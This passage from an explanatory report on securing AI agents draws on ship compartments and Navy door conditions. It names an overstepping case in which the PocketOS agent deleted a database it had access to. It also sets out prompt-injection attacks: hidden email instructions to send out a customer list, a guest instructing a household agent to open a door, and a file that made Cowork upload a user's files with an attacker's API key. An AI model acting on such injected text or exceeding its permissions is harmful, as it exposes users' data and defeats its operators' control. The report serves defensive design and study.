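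Shuffle sharding uses the same eight workers but lets the pairs overlap. There are 28 ways to choose two workers from eight, so one customer might use workers 1 and 4 while another uses 1 and 8. If the first customer's requests crash workers 1 and 4, the second can still use worker 8. Only customers with the same pair, about 1 in 28 of the others, lose service completely.

The chance that two customers share all the same resources falls quickly as the system grows. Amazon's Route 53, which directs internet traffic to the right addresses, has 2,048 virtual servers and gives each customer domain four of them. That allows about 730 billion combinations, and Amazon ensures that no two domains share more than two servers. For a service with overlapping queues, the AWS Compute Blog puts the chance that two customers share the same pair at 0.02%. With three queues each, the chance drops to 0.0006%.

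Partial overlap is common, however. With eight workers assigned in pairs, another customer has a 12 in 28 chance of sharing exactly one worker with the harmful customer. That customer keeps its service only if its software retries on the other worker and that worker has spare capacity. Several harmful customers at once also reduce the benefit. Two whose pairs share no worker would stop four workers, and 6 of the 28 pairs lie wholly within those four, so about 21% of customers would lose service.

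For agents, the main drawback of shuffle sharding is that a leak can expose more customers' secrets. A crashed worker does little harm to a customer who has another one, but a hijacked agent that can read everything on a worker exposes every customer who uses that worker. In the eight-worker example, 13 of the 28 pairs include at least one of the two affected workers, so a leak could reach about 46% of the other customers, compared with 25% under four fixed pairs. Shuffle sharding suits workers that hold no lasting data or credentials. Fixed cells are safer where agents handle customers' private records, and a separate credential for each customer is safer still.

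A company can combine the two kinds of division. Four powers and ten customer groups make forty compartments, so an agent that issues refunds for one group would have no credentials for mail or for any other group's payments. The agents in all forty compartments might still run the same model.

### Failures with a common cause

Suppose two cells each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from something the cells share, such as a faulty update, and that this stops both of them. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and a simple way to calculate it is the beta-factor model, in which β is the shared fraction of failures and *q* is each cell's chance of failing:

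joint failure = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

With β = 0.1 and *q* = 0.01, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. The risk is almost eleven times what it would be if the cells failed independently, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third cell hardly helps, because the chance that all three fail together is still about 0.001. If the failures were independent, that chance would be one in a million.

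The ship rule partly accounts for this problem, because its damage cases include groups of compartments that one collision opens together, as the iceberg did on the *Titanic*. But those groups are always adjacent, and the calculation assumes a single breach in the hull. Cells can fail together without being adjacent. A bad model update could make the first and fortieth cells fail in the same minute without affecting those between them, depending on which cells had installed it.

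Shared parts also limit how much duplication can improve reliability. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the beta-factor model to three language models that vote on an answer. If the software that counts the votes fails on some fraction of tasks, the whole system fails at least that often, however many models are voting. A login service or credential store that every cell depends on also sets a minimum failure rate for the whole system.

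### How often models make the same mistake

The value of β for agents depends partly on whether language models fail on the same things. Researchers have measured this in several ways since 2025 and found a large overlap.

The most direct evidence on cells that all run the same model comes from Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They gave pairs of agents thousands of tasks with fixed rules, and a program checked whether each agent broke any mandatory rule. In the main experiment, both agents ran the same model and the first handed its work to the second. One failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both failed 90%.

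Some of that overlap could come from the handoff, since the second agent may have inherited the first one's errors. To check this, another set-up gave each task to two agents running the same model, neither of which saw the other's work. Both still failed on 83–85% of the tasks where either did. If that overlap held for two cells that each fail 1% of the time, both would fail together about 0.9% of the time, so two cells would be barely safer than one. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the experiment used a fairly small model on tasks it often failed, and rare failures of stronger models may overlap less.

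Switching one agent to a different model reduced the association between the agents' failures in all three arrangements that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested. Using a model from a different company did not consistently reduce it further. In the handoff experiment, agents running models from two companies still failed together on 79% of the tasks where either failed.

Models from different companies also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement is expected, because a plausible wrong option can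 mislead many models. But more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs. This is evidence against the idea that failures will become more independent as models improve.

Later work suggests the same for models that judge other models' answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), close to the 0.40 among models in Google's Gemini family. The correlation fell to 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a smaller, openly available one, so fairly independent errors are possible, though the smaller models were less accurate. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a higher average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared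 with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

These correlations weaken the popular safeguard of having several models check a decision before an agent acts on it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of the fifteen models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

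Voting can still protect an owner who does not know which model is best. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read official web pages on nine chemicals and list the hazard warnings. On the chemicals with several warnings, the weakest model failed 30 of 70 runs, the middle one failed 7 of 69, and the best failed none. The majority vote failed 1 of 70. That is far better than the weakest model and no better than the best, though nine chemicals are too few to tell the vote and the best model apart with confidence.

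Choosing models that work differently from one another also helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well the responses of 38 models compressed together, on the theory that models that produce text in similar ways will make similar mistakes. When groups of five were chosen to differ on this measure, their majority votes were wrong about 10% less often than those of other equally capable groups.

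Most of these experiments gave every model the same question, but cells usually handle different customers and work, so two cells running one model may fail fairly independently on an ordinary day. The overlap becomes dangerous when the same trigger reaches every cell, such as a misleading page in shared documentation, a malicious email sent to every customer, or a new model version with a recurring fault. The index should count these cases as damage to several compartments. If a shared trigger turned a tenth of the single-compartment failures in the invented example into failures of all four compartments, *A* would fall from 0.871 to 0.797.

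Installing a new model version in one cell and waiting before updating the rest is an easy way to remove one such trigger. Running a different model in the payments compartment might also help, but the evidence supports assuming only a modest benefit. A transfer limit enforced by the bank would hold even if every agent in the deployment made the same mistake.

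## Dividing an agent's permissions

A bank's transfer limit works because the bank enforces it and the agent cannot change it. The barriers inside an agent deployment likewise need a system other than the model to decide whether each action goes ahead. Computer scientists worked out the main rules for this long before language models existed.

### Older rules for dividing authority

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One was least privilege, which they valued mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Another was complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. The two principles depend on each other, and a narrow permission achieves little if some route bypasses the check, just as the Quanzhou ship's bulkheads achieved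 little while their drainage holes stayed open.

Norm Hardy described a different weakness in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell it where to save debugging output, and when one user named the billing file in that same directory, the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and nothing limited the compiler's permission to saving statistics.

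An agent can easily become a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them, because requests and data both reach it as text. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested a household agent that could read guests' messages and open the front door. They combined an owner's request to read the messages with a guest's instruction to open the door, which the guest had no authority to do. The attack often worked even on a model trained to resist such instructions.

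Ji and colleagues count any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request as privilege escalation. A program could enforce that definition if it were given the minimum, but usually nobody knows the minimum in advance. For example, an agent asked to "deal with this email" may need one tool or several.

Software engineers also have a bulkhead pattern, which Michael Nygard popularised in *Release It!* (2007). Suppose a shop's website calls a payment service and a review service through one shared pool of connections. If the review service hangs, stuck requests can use up the whole pool and stop payments too. If each service has its own pool, the site loses only its reviews. Separate pools protect capacity, but they don't limit what an agent can do with a token that works on both services, so an agent deployment also has to divide permissions.

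### One action through five boundaries

Suppose a customer emails an online shop about a broken kettle, and the shop's agent starts to refund £40. The email also contains hidden instructions for the agent to send the shop's customer list to an outside address.

The agent first presents a token, and the login service checks whether it is valid and who it belongs to. This establishes who is calling but not what the caller may do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about valid credentials. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store. The agent's environment gets a weaker token for that session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's credentials. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suspects the answer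 is a mixture.

The operating system checks which files a process may open and whether it may read, change or delete them. A process handling a refund needs one order record, so it should have no access to the customer list. Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, read-and-write, or read-and-write without deletion. Software should follow any symbolic link before approving a path. These links are folder entries that point to files elsewhere, so approving the path first can let the agent reach files outside the folder.

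The network boundary is usually a proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through. It checks each destination against a list of allowed addresses. The shop's list includes the payment service but not the attacker's address.

Next, a gateway between the agent and its tools checks the tool's name and the details of the call. It might allow a refund only on the current order and only up to the price paid. Jarmak warns against blocking or allowing a whole command-line program, because the same program may both read data harmlessly and make destructive changes.

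Finally, the payment system itself checks whether the order exists, whether someone has already refunded it, and whether the amount is under the daily limit. Backups need protection at this last boundary too. Jarmak would let an agent see when the latest backup ran but would keep every credential that can delete backups out of its reach. Indirect access counts too, because an agent that cannot delete a backup itself might still be able to take on an administrator's role, edit an access policy, or ask a more powerful service to delete it.

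In this example, the file and network boundaries would each stop the theft of the customer list. If the hidden text had asked for a £4,000 refund, the tool gateway or the payment system would have refused it. But a £40 refund for a working kettle would pass all five checks, because it looks the same as a legitimate refund.

All five checks have to run outside the model, because an instruction in a prompt doesn't change what the agent is able to do. In a benchmark of agents that access company data, Jarmak replaced one such instruction by assigning the files to a different user account, so the operating system refused the agent's writes whatever the model produced. Jarmak also recommends testing that each boundary stops the ordinary account from taking the forbidden action, and that an account with extra permission can take the one action it is meant for but not closely related destructive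 ones.

Checking whether agents finish their work is a poor substitute for these tests. Jarmak cites Zhou and colleagues (2026), who ran 6,560 trials on tasks with planted risks. In about 66% of the trials, the agent completed the task and also did something unsafe.

The identity check is not enough on its own. In the credential theft that Anthropic staged in February 2026, the request came from an authorised user. Staff afterwards shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's messaging system, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

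### Three ways to isolate an agent

Anthropic uses a different enclosure for each of its three main agent products, based partly on how well the typical user can judge what the agent is doing.

| Enclosure | What the agent's code can still reach | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived container (claude.ai) | Temporary files on Anthropic's servers, for one session | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files |
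| Operating-system sandbox (Claude Code) | Files on the user's machine to read, and the project folder to change; no network by default | The user must be able to judge requests for exceptions |
| Virtual machine (Claude Cowork) | The folders the user shares | A whole simulated computer has to start up, and security software cannot see inside it |

Containers are the most restrictive of the three. The code runs on Anthropic's servers and its files are deleted when the session ends, so a mistake destroys very little. But the agent also can't do most of the work people want a coding agent for, such as changing an existing project on their own machine.

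Claude Code's sandbox lets commands run mostly without interruption, and Anthropic found that it cut approval requests by 84%. But a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, so a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user can lead to a command running outside the sandbox.

A separate problem was that Claude Code used to read a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. An attacker could therefore put a command in a shared project and have it run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic received three reports of this general kind of flaw between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed them by reading the settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

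Cowork's users are less likely to understand a command, so Anthropic gave them a boundary that does not depend on their judgement. The boundary is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Originally the whole agent ran inside it, and no component outside could grant an exception.

When the agent's control loop ran inside the virtual machine, the product became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop outside but kept the virtual machine for code that the agent executes. It also moved the user's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, since some of them need access to databases and other programs on the user's computer. Administrators now have to decide which of those servers to trust, much as they do with other installed software.

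An isolated virtual machine is also harder to monitor. Companies found that the security software on their computers could not inspect Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this falls short of live monitoring.

None of the three enclosures protects the files and services that the agent is allowed to use. A hijacked Cowork agent can still ruin every file in a folder it has permission to change, and each added connector gives it access to another outside service. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends nesting several limits, from the sandbox through file and network rules to caps on requests and spending. The outer limits can then restrain an agent that misuses something the inner ones allow.

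### An approved destination

Cowork's network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's API because the product cannot work without it. An outside report showed that this one exception was enough for an attacker to steal files. A malicious file placed in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its approved list.

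Every component worked as designed. The mistake was treating the list as a set of safe places, because each entry gave access to every function at that address, for any account. Crane's token at PocketOS had the same flaw, since it worked for far more than its intended job.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second check inside the virtual machine. A proxy there now passes a request to Anthropic only if it carries the session token issued to that machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. The check has to run inside the machine because a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's request once it reaches Anthropic's servers.

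Anthropic also noticed that the failure was in software it had written itself, and that the widely used isolation tools underneath had not failed. It advises relying on mature components where they exist. The advice is based on one company's experience with a few products, but it is plausible because many more people have attacked the standard tools than custom software.

### Separating untrusted text from powerful actions

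File and network boundaries apply the same way to every task. Three other designs address prompt injection more directly by limiting what an agent can do once it has read something an attacker might have written.

The simplest way to divide an agent's permissions is to follow a rule of thumb. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. In Meta's example, an email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies has all three. A designer could remove the third by having the assistant save drafts without sending them. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* adds that an agent that needs all three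 should work under supervision, such as human approval.

According to *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), mbgsec's commentary on Meta's post, the rule has a precedent in a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's policy concerns code that handles untrustworthy input, is written in an unsafe programming language and runs with high privileges.

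Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) shows Meta's three properties as overlapping circles and labels the overlap of any two "Safe". An agent with only two of the properties is, at most, safe from prompt injection. The PocketOS agent had access to a sensitive system and could change it, a combination the rule permits. It deleted the database even though, as far as the published accounts show, it had read nothing hostile.

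#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program that carries out the request. A quarantined model handles the data and has no tools.

Suppose the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The program fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the summary to that colleague. Hidden text in the notes could make the summary false, but it could not add a second recipient, because the program is already fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can take only the steps set by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted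 data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs.

A fixed program doesn't stop every attack. If it takes an email address from the notes, an attacker can supply a false one. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from, and can apply rules such as a ban on sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it. But according to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby and colleagues found that a value can keep its trusted label even when untrusted data determined whether the program changed it.

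Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without such rules on a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Several agents shared each task, and each agent ran CaMeL separately. Across 949 attacks per model, the attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still worked had all passed from one agent to another inside an instruction, a route that single-agent CaMeL does not guard.

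Most of that improvement came from older models. With CaMeL, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. Even without CaMeL, only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading the GPT-5.5 result as immunity, since attackers who adapted their methods in larger contests succeeded against every leading model tested. For newer models, CaMeL's guarantee is therefore a stronger reason to use it than its benchmark scores.

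The guarantee limits what the agent can do. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a program before seeing any data, so the agent could not add a step when a result showed that one was needed. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

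#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read untrusted data and change its plan, but checks every tool call against a written policy. The policy lists the permitted tools and details of each call, and blocks anything else. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The policy goes through these stages:

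1. At first the agent may only search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and sending Slack messages. This widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows to allow messages to that name only. Narrowing takes effect automatically.
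4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

The important step is telling a wider policy from a narrower one. If *P* is the current policy, *P′* is the proposed one, and *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, a change takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

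The new policy must allow nothing that the old one forbade. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true at once, checks this without using a language model, so even a policy model that follows an injected instruction cannot give the agent more permissions unnoticed.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of attacks, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task success stayed about the same. These figures come from a deliberately weak set-up in which the system automatically approved every change that widened the agent's permissions, so they show that the policy model usually wrote sensible rules but don't test the guarantee. The first policy alone reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded, and only 6%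 of changes needed approval.

Progent checks only tool calls. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent does not stop an attack on the agent's written answer, and that its protection depends on correct and complete policies. An injected instruction can also work through a permitted call. In the example, the policy fixed the recipient of the Slack message but not its contents.

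Evidence that companies use these designs in production is much thinner than the benchmark evidence. Progent's developers connected it to LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and OpenHands, which are tools for building or running agents, but they did so for their own tests. Research groups have adapted CaMeL's code for further experiments. Meta's rule needs no software, so outsiders cannot easily count the teams that follow it. By contrast, Anthropic's three enclosures are all part of products that people already use.

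### Authority that shrinks with each delegation

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. If a handover passes on all the first agent's permissions, a hijacked helper would be as dangerous as the agent that called it. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives a formal rule for reducing permissions at each handover and a proof of what the rule guarantees.

An agent's scope has four parts,

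*S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*),

where *R* is the set of resources it may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle, and *X* the pairs of actions it may not combine. When one agent delegates to another, the new scope combines the first agent's scope with the one set for the second agent's role:

*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

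The second agent keeps only the permissions found in both scopes, and it inherits the prohibitions from both.

Each agent also has a damage budget. The company gives every resource *r* a score, *blast*(*r*), between 0 and 1. The agent at position *i* in the chain can reach

*BR*ᵢ = {*r* in *R*ᵢ : *blast*(*r*) ≤ *ceiling*ᵢ − *spent*ᵢ}.

Muruaga's containment theorem states that a helper can never reach anything that the agent before it could not (*BR*ᵢ ⊆ *BR*ᵢ₋₁ at every step). This follows because the helper's resources are a subset of the previous agent's, its ceiling is no higher, and everything the previous agent has already used counts against it, so its remaining budget cannot be larger.

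When one agent calls another, the amount the first has used must carry over to the second. Suppose mail scores 0.2, refunds 0.4 and the customer database 0.6. A coordinating agent has access to all three and a ceiling of 0.8, of which it has used 0.3. With 0.5 left, it can still use mail or refunds but not the database. It calls a helper that has access to refunds and the database and a ceiling of 0.7. If the helper inherits the 0.3, it has 0.4 left and can use only refunds. If the helper starts from zero, it has the full 0.7 and can use the database, even though the coordinator no longer can.

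The theorem also assumes that scores are the same for every agent in the chain, and that ordinary software outside the models calculates the scopes and keeps the accounts. It does not protect against an attacker who takes over that software. Because a set is a subset of itself, the theorem does not require authority to shrink, and a company that gives every role full permissions satisfies it.

The proof covers only a single chain, so it does not guarantee a limit on total use when one agent calls ten helpers at once. If each helper had its own account, each could use the whole remaining budget. An implementation would need one account shared by all the helpers.

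A second theorem covers forbidden combinations. Reading a confidential document and sending an external email may each be fine, but doing both in one session can leak the document. Muruaga's system records the types of action already taken and blocks any that would complete a forbidden pair. This is a more selective version of Meta's rule because it can ban one risky combination and leave others available. The theorem shows that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome, as long as the list of forbidden pairs covers every such outcome and the system checks actions one at a time.

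In tests on the 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent, the full list blocked every attack, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing from the list. Even with the full list, 60.4% of attacks succeeded in the cases where a single permitted action did the harm.

Muruaga also tested the system on AgentDojo as if the model had been completely taken over, by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The system reduced the success rate of attacks that sent data or money out from 75–100%, depending on the type, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for other manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries. This is a harder test of a boundary than an ordinary injection benchmark, because the model's own resistance contributes nothing. It is still limited, because the attacker made one fixed move and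 did not react to being blocked.

Strict enforcement also reduced success on legitimate tasks by 13.9 percentage points. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. In a separate comparison using hand-written policies, Muruaga's system and an earlier version of Progent both stopped every attack and had similar task success.

A rule that applies only within a session can miss harmful combinations of actions spread across sessions. Muruaga's system allows an agent to read a document in one session and send it in the next, because the record of past actions starts over each session. Meta's rule has the same limit. This matters more as agents keep notes between sessions. Anthropic warns that a hidden instruction saved in an agent's memory would load again every time the agent starts.

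### Narrow permissions and partial information

An agent with few permissions may act badly because it cannot see enough. For example, an agent that cannot see which version of a program is live might confidently recommend the wrong repair. Jarmak cites one organisation's account of using agents internally for a year, which reports that agents reasoned from incomplete information when their permissions were too narrow, and that small mistakes had large consequences when permissions were too broad.

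Jarmak proposes setting read and write permissions separately, with wide read access and narrow write access. For example, an agent investigating a failed software release can read the release settings, logs and health checks, and compare the live version with the intended one, but it cannot change any of them. If it recommends going back to an earlier version, it specifies the service, the version and the expected effect. A separate account then gets permission for that one operation, and the permission expires afterwards.

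This answers the objection for mistakes and sabotage but not for leaks, because an agent can disclose anything it can read. Logs can also contain text written by outsiders. An agent that reads both logs and private data has two of Meta's three properties, so under that rule it should not be able to change anything or send data out. Broad read access is fairly safe for an agent that can report only to the people it works for, but much less safe for one that can also browse the web. Even an agent that can report only to those people should not be able to read some secrets, such as passwords.

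The evidence for dividing permissions in this way is practical experience. Jarmak found no controlled comparison of agents with broad and narrow access. The drops in task success under CaMeL and under Muruaga's system come closest to measuring how much dividing permissions reduces performance, but they vary so much between models and tasks that a team would have to measure its own.

When a platform doesn't offer a narrow enough permission, Jarmak suggests putting a small service in front of it that offers only specific operations. At PocketOS, such a service could have held the Railway token and offered two functions, adding a domain and removing one. The agent would have called the service without holding the token, so it could not have used the token to delete a volume. However, the service would have been new, custom-built software, and Anthropic's own containment failed in its custom-built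 software. PocketOS would have had to test that a request to add a domain succeeded and a request to delete a volume failed.

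## Opening and closing access during work

Sailors have to pass through bulkheads to reach machinery, stores and each other, so warships have doors and hatches, and rules about when each may be open. Agents need similar rules about access, because an agent that normally only reads a database may need permission to change it for ten minutes.

### X-ray, Yoke and Zebra

On American warships, most doors, hatches and valves are marked with a letter that shows the crew when to close them. The U.S. Navy's *Damage Control*, a chapter from a training manual for sailors, describes three settings for the whole ship.

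| Condition | When the crew sets it | Fittings the crew closes |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray | In port during working hours, with no threat of attack or bad weather | X |
| Yoke | At sea, and in port in wartime | X and Y |
| Zebra | At battle stations, after a collision, when entering or leaving port in wartime, or to contain fire or flooding | X, Y and Z |

Each opening is marked in advance with a letter that shows how much the crew needs it, so nobody has to argue about individual doors in an emergency. Valves marked W stay open in all three conditions because the engines and fire pumps depend on them.

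A sailor must ask before opening a closed fitting. According to *Material Conditions Of Readiness*, from another Navy training text, permission normally comes from the officer of the deck or from damage control central, the station that directs the response to damage. At battle stations, the officers of the repair parties control the fittings in their own areas. Only the captain can allow a zebra fitting with a circle round the letter to be open, and someone must guard it so that it can be closed immediately. Sailors can open circled X and Y fittings without special permission for certain routine jobs, such as equipment checks, but must close them after passing through.

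The crew also keeps a log of exceptions. Before opening a door, a sailor requests the opening and logs it. Afterwards, the sailor closes the door and then logs it as closed. If a sailor following this order is interrupted, the log may list a closed door as open, but it will not list an open door as closed. A second log lists fittings that don't work.

Closing access takes time. On 22 June 1893, HMS *Camperdown* rammed the British battleship HMS *Victoria* during manoeuvres off Tripoli, in what is now Lebanon. It was a hot afternoon, and *Victoria*'s watertight doors were open. The order to close them came only about a minute before the collision, too late for the crew to finish. Water spread through the forward compartments and, as the bow sank, poured in through openings higher up. *Victoria* capsized within about a quarter of an hour, and 358 men died. The navy's chief designer, William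 White, later concluded that she would have stayed afloat if the crew had closed her doors and gun ports in time.

### The *Helge Ingstad*

The crew of the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* had much longer. The last people on board left about two and a half hours after the collision, but many of the ship's doors and hatches were still open. The fullest account is the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Part two report on the collision between the frigate HNoMS ‘Helge Ingstad’* (2021).

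At 04:01 on 8 November 2018, the frigate collided with the tanker *Sola TS* in the Hjeltefjord, near Bergen. The impact damaged 46 metres of the frigate's starboard side and briefly cut its electric power. The bridge crew believed they could not control the engines or rudders, and the ship ran aground ten minutes after the collision. All 137 people on board survived.

The collision flooded a sleeping area and a storeroom. The next compartment forward held generators. Most of the hole there was above the waterline, and the crew controlled the leak by stuffing the hole with rags and packing. The grounding then pushed the stern down, which put the hole under water, and the generator room flooded too.

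Soon afterwards, water appeared in the gear room, which the collision had not damaged. It had entered the hollow propeller shafts in the generator room, run through them past the engine room, and come out through a coupling. The officer in charge of damage control had a chart that covered flooding in up to three neighbouring compartments, but this flooding did not fit it. He advised the captain that the ship might be lost, and the captain ordered the ship abandoned at 04:51. A small group stayed until about 06:30. Before leaving, they discussed closing the doors and hatches below, but the same officer advised against going back down.

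Early accounts blamed the shafts. Three weeks after the accident, the investigators issued a preliminary report with a safety warning and asked the shipbuilder, Navantia, to check whether other ships had the same problem. Some Norwegian crews already knew about it. After steam set off alarms in both rooms in 2013–14, a test showed smoke travelling through a shaft. Damage control officers emailed each other about the result, but nobody entered it in the navy's fault-recording system.

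The final report instead concluded from stability calculations that the shafts and the grounding had made matters worse but were not decisive. With the openings as the crew left them, the ship would have sunk even without them. Closing the openings could have kept her afloat. The shafts also contributed to the decision to leave, because unexplained water in an undamaged compartment made the crew doubt the other compartments.

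The doors were open for several reasons. The Norwegian navy uses three levels much like the American ones, and the frigate was sailing at the middle level, Yankee. Under the navy's handbook, a general alarm automatically brought in the highest level, Zulu. In practice, frigate crews did not close everything at once, because they wanted to move equipment quickly to the damage. Training with other NATO navies had encouraged this. Some openings should have been closed even at Yankee.

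The markings were also unreliable. The authorities had been revising them since 2012, different frigates used different versions, and the *Helge Ingstad*'s control system did not match the version in use on board.

Some doors and hatches also stayed open because of pumping. The fixed pumps never worked properly, partly because leaking valves let air into the pipes, so the crew brought out portable ones. Their hoses and cables ran through the doors and hatches, which could not close while they were there. The investigators judged that the portable pumps were too small to control the flooding, so leaving the openings clear for them could not have saved the ship.

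The investigators thought it understandable that nobody went back below, given what the crew knew. They put more of the blame on the navy, which had lost the frigate *Oslo* after a grounding in 1994 and had been told then that incomplete closing contributed to the loss. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority recommended that the navy define when portable pumps are useful and find ways to fight damage while keeping the compartments watertight.

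### Temporary access for agents

Computer access can close automatically if it depends on a temporary credential, which is a token with an expiry time. Typically, the agent starts without write access and requests it for a particular task. A program outside the model checks the request and issues a token that allows, say, changes to one table for 15 minutes. After that, the database rejects the token. The session token that Anthropic gives Claude Cowork follows the same principle.

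Suppose an agent needs write access for 15 minutes a day. A permanent token works for all 1,440 minutes of the day, so a thief can use it whenever they find it. If the agent got a new 15-minute token each day instead, a valid token would exist only about 1% of the time. If Crane's domain token at PocketOS had expired when the domain work was done, the agent there could not have used it.

An agent can still do damage before its token expires, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Temporary tokens therefore still need narrow permissions. They also lose most of their value if software renews them automatically without checking that the task is still running.

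People often undo this kind of protection by granting standing approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that the coding tools Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish between approving one action and granting permission for a whole session or longer. It also warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because the user may be tired or in a hurry. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" options widen an agent's access without the user noticing.

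Many users leave access open in this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. It says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

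Irreversible actions call for a separate decision, like the captain's permission for a circled Zebra fitting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand control to a person, who can change the details of an action before it runs.

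The type of action is a poor guide to whether someone can reverse it. Deleting a file may be a disaster if no other copy exists, but is otherwise a nuisance. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

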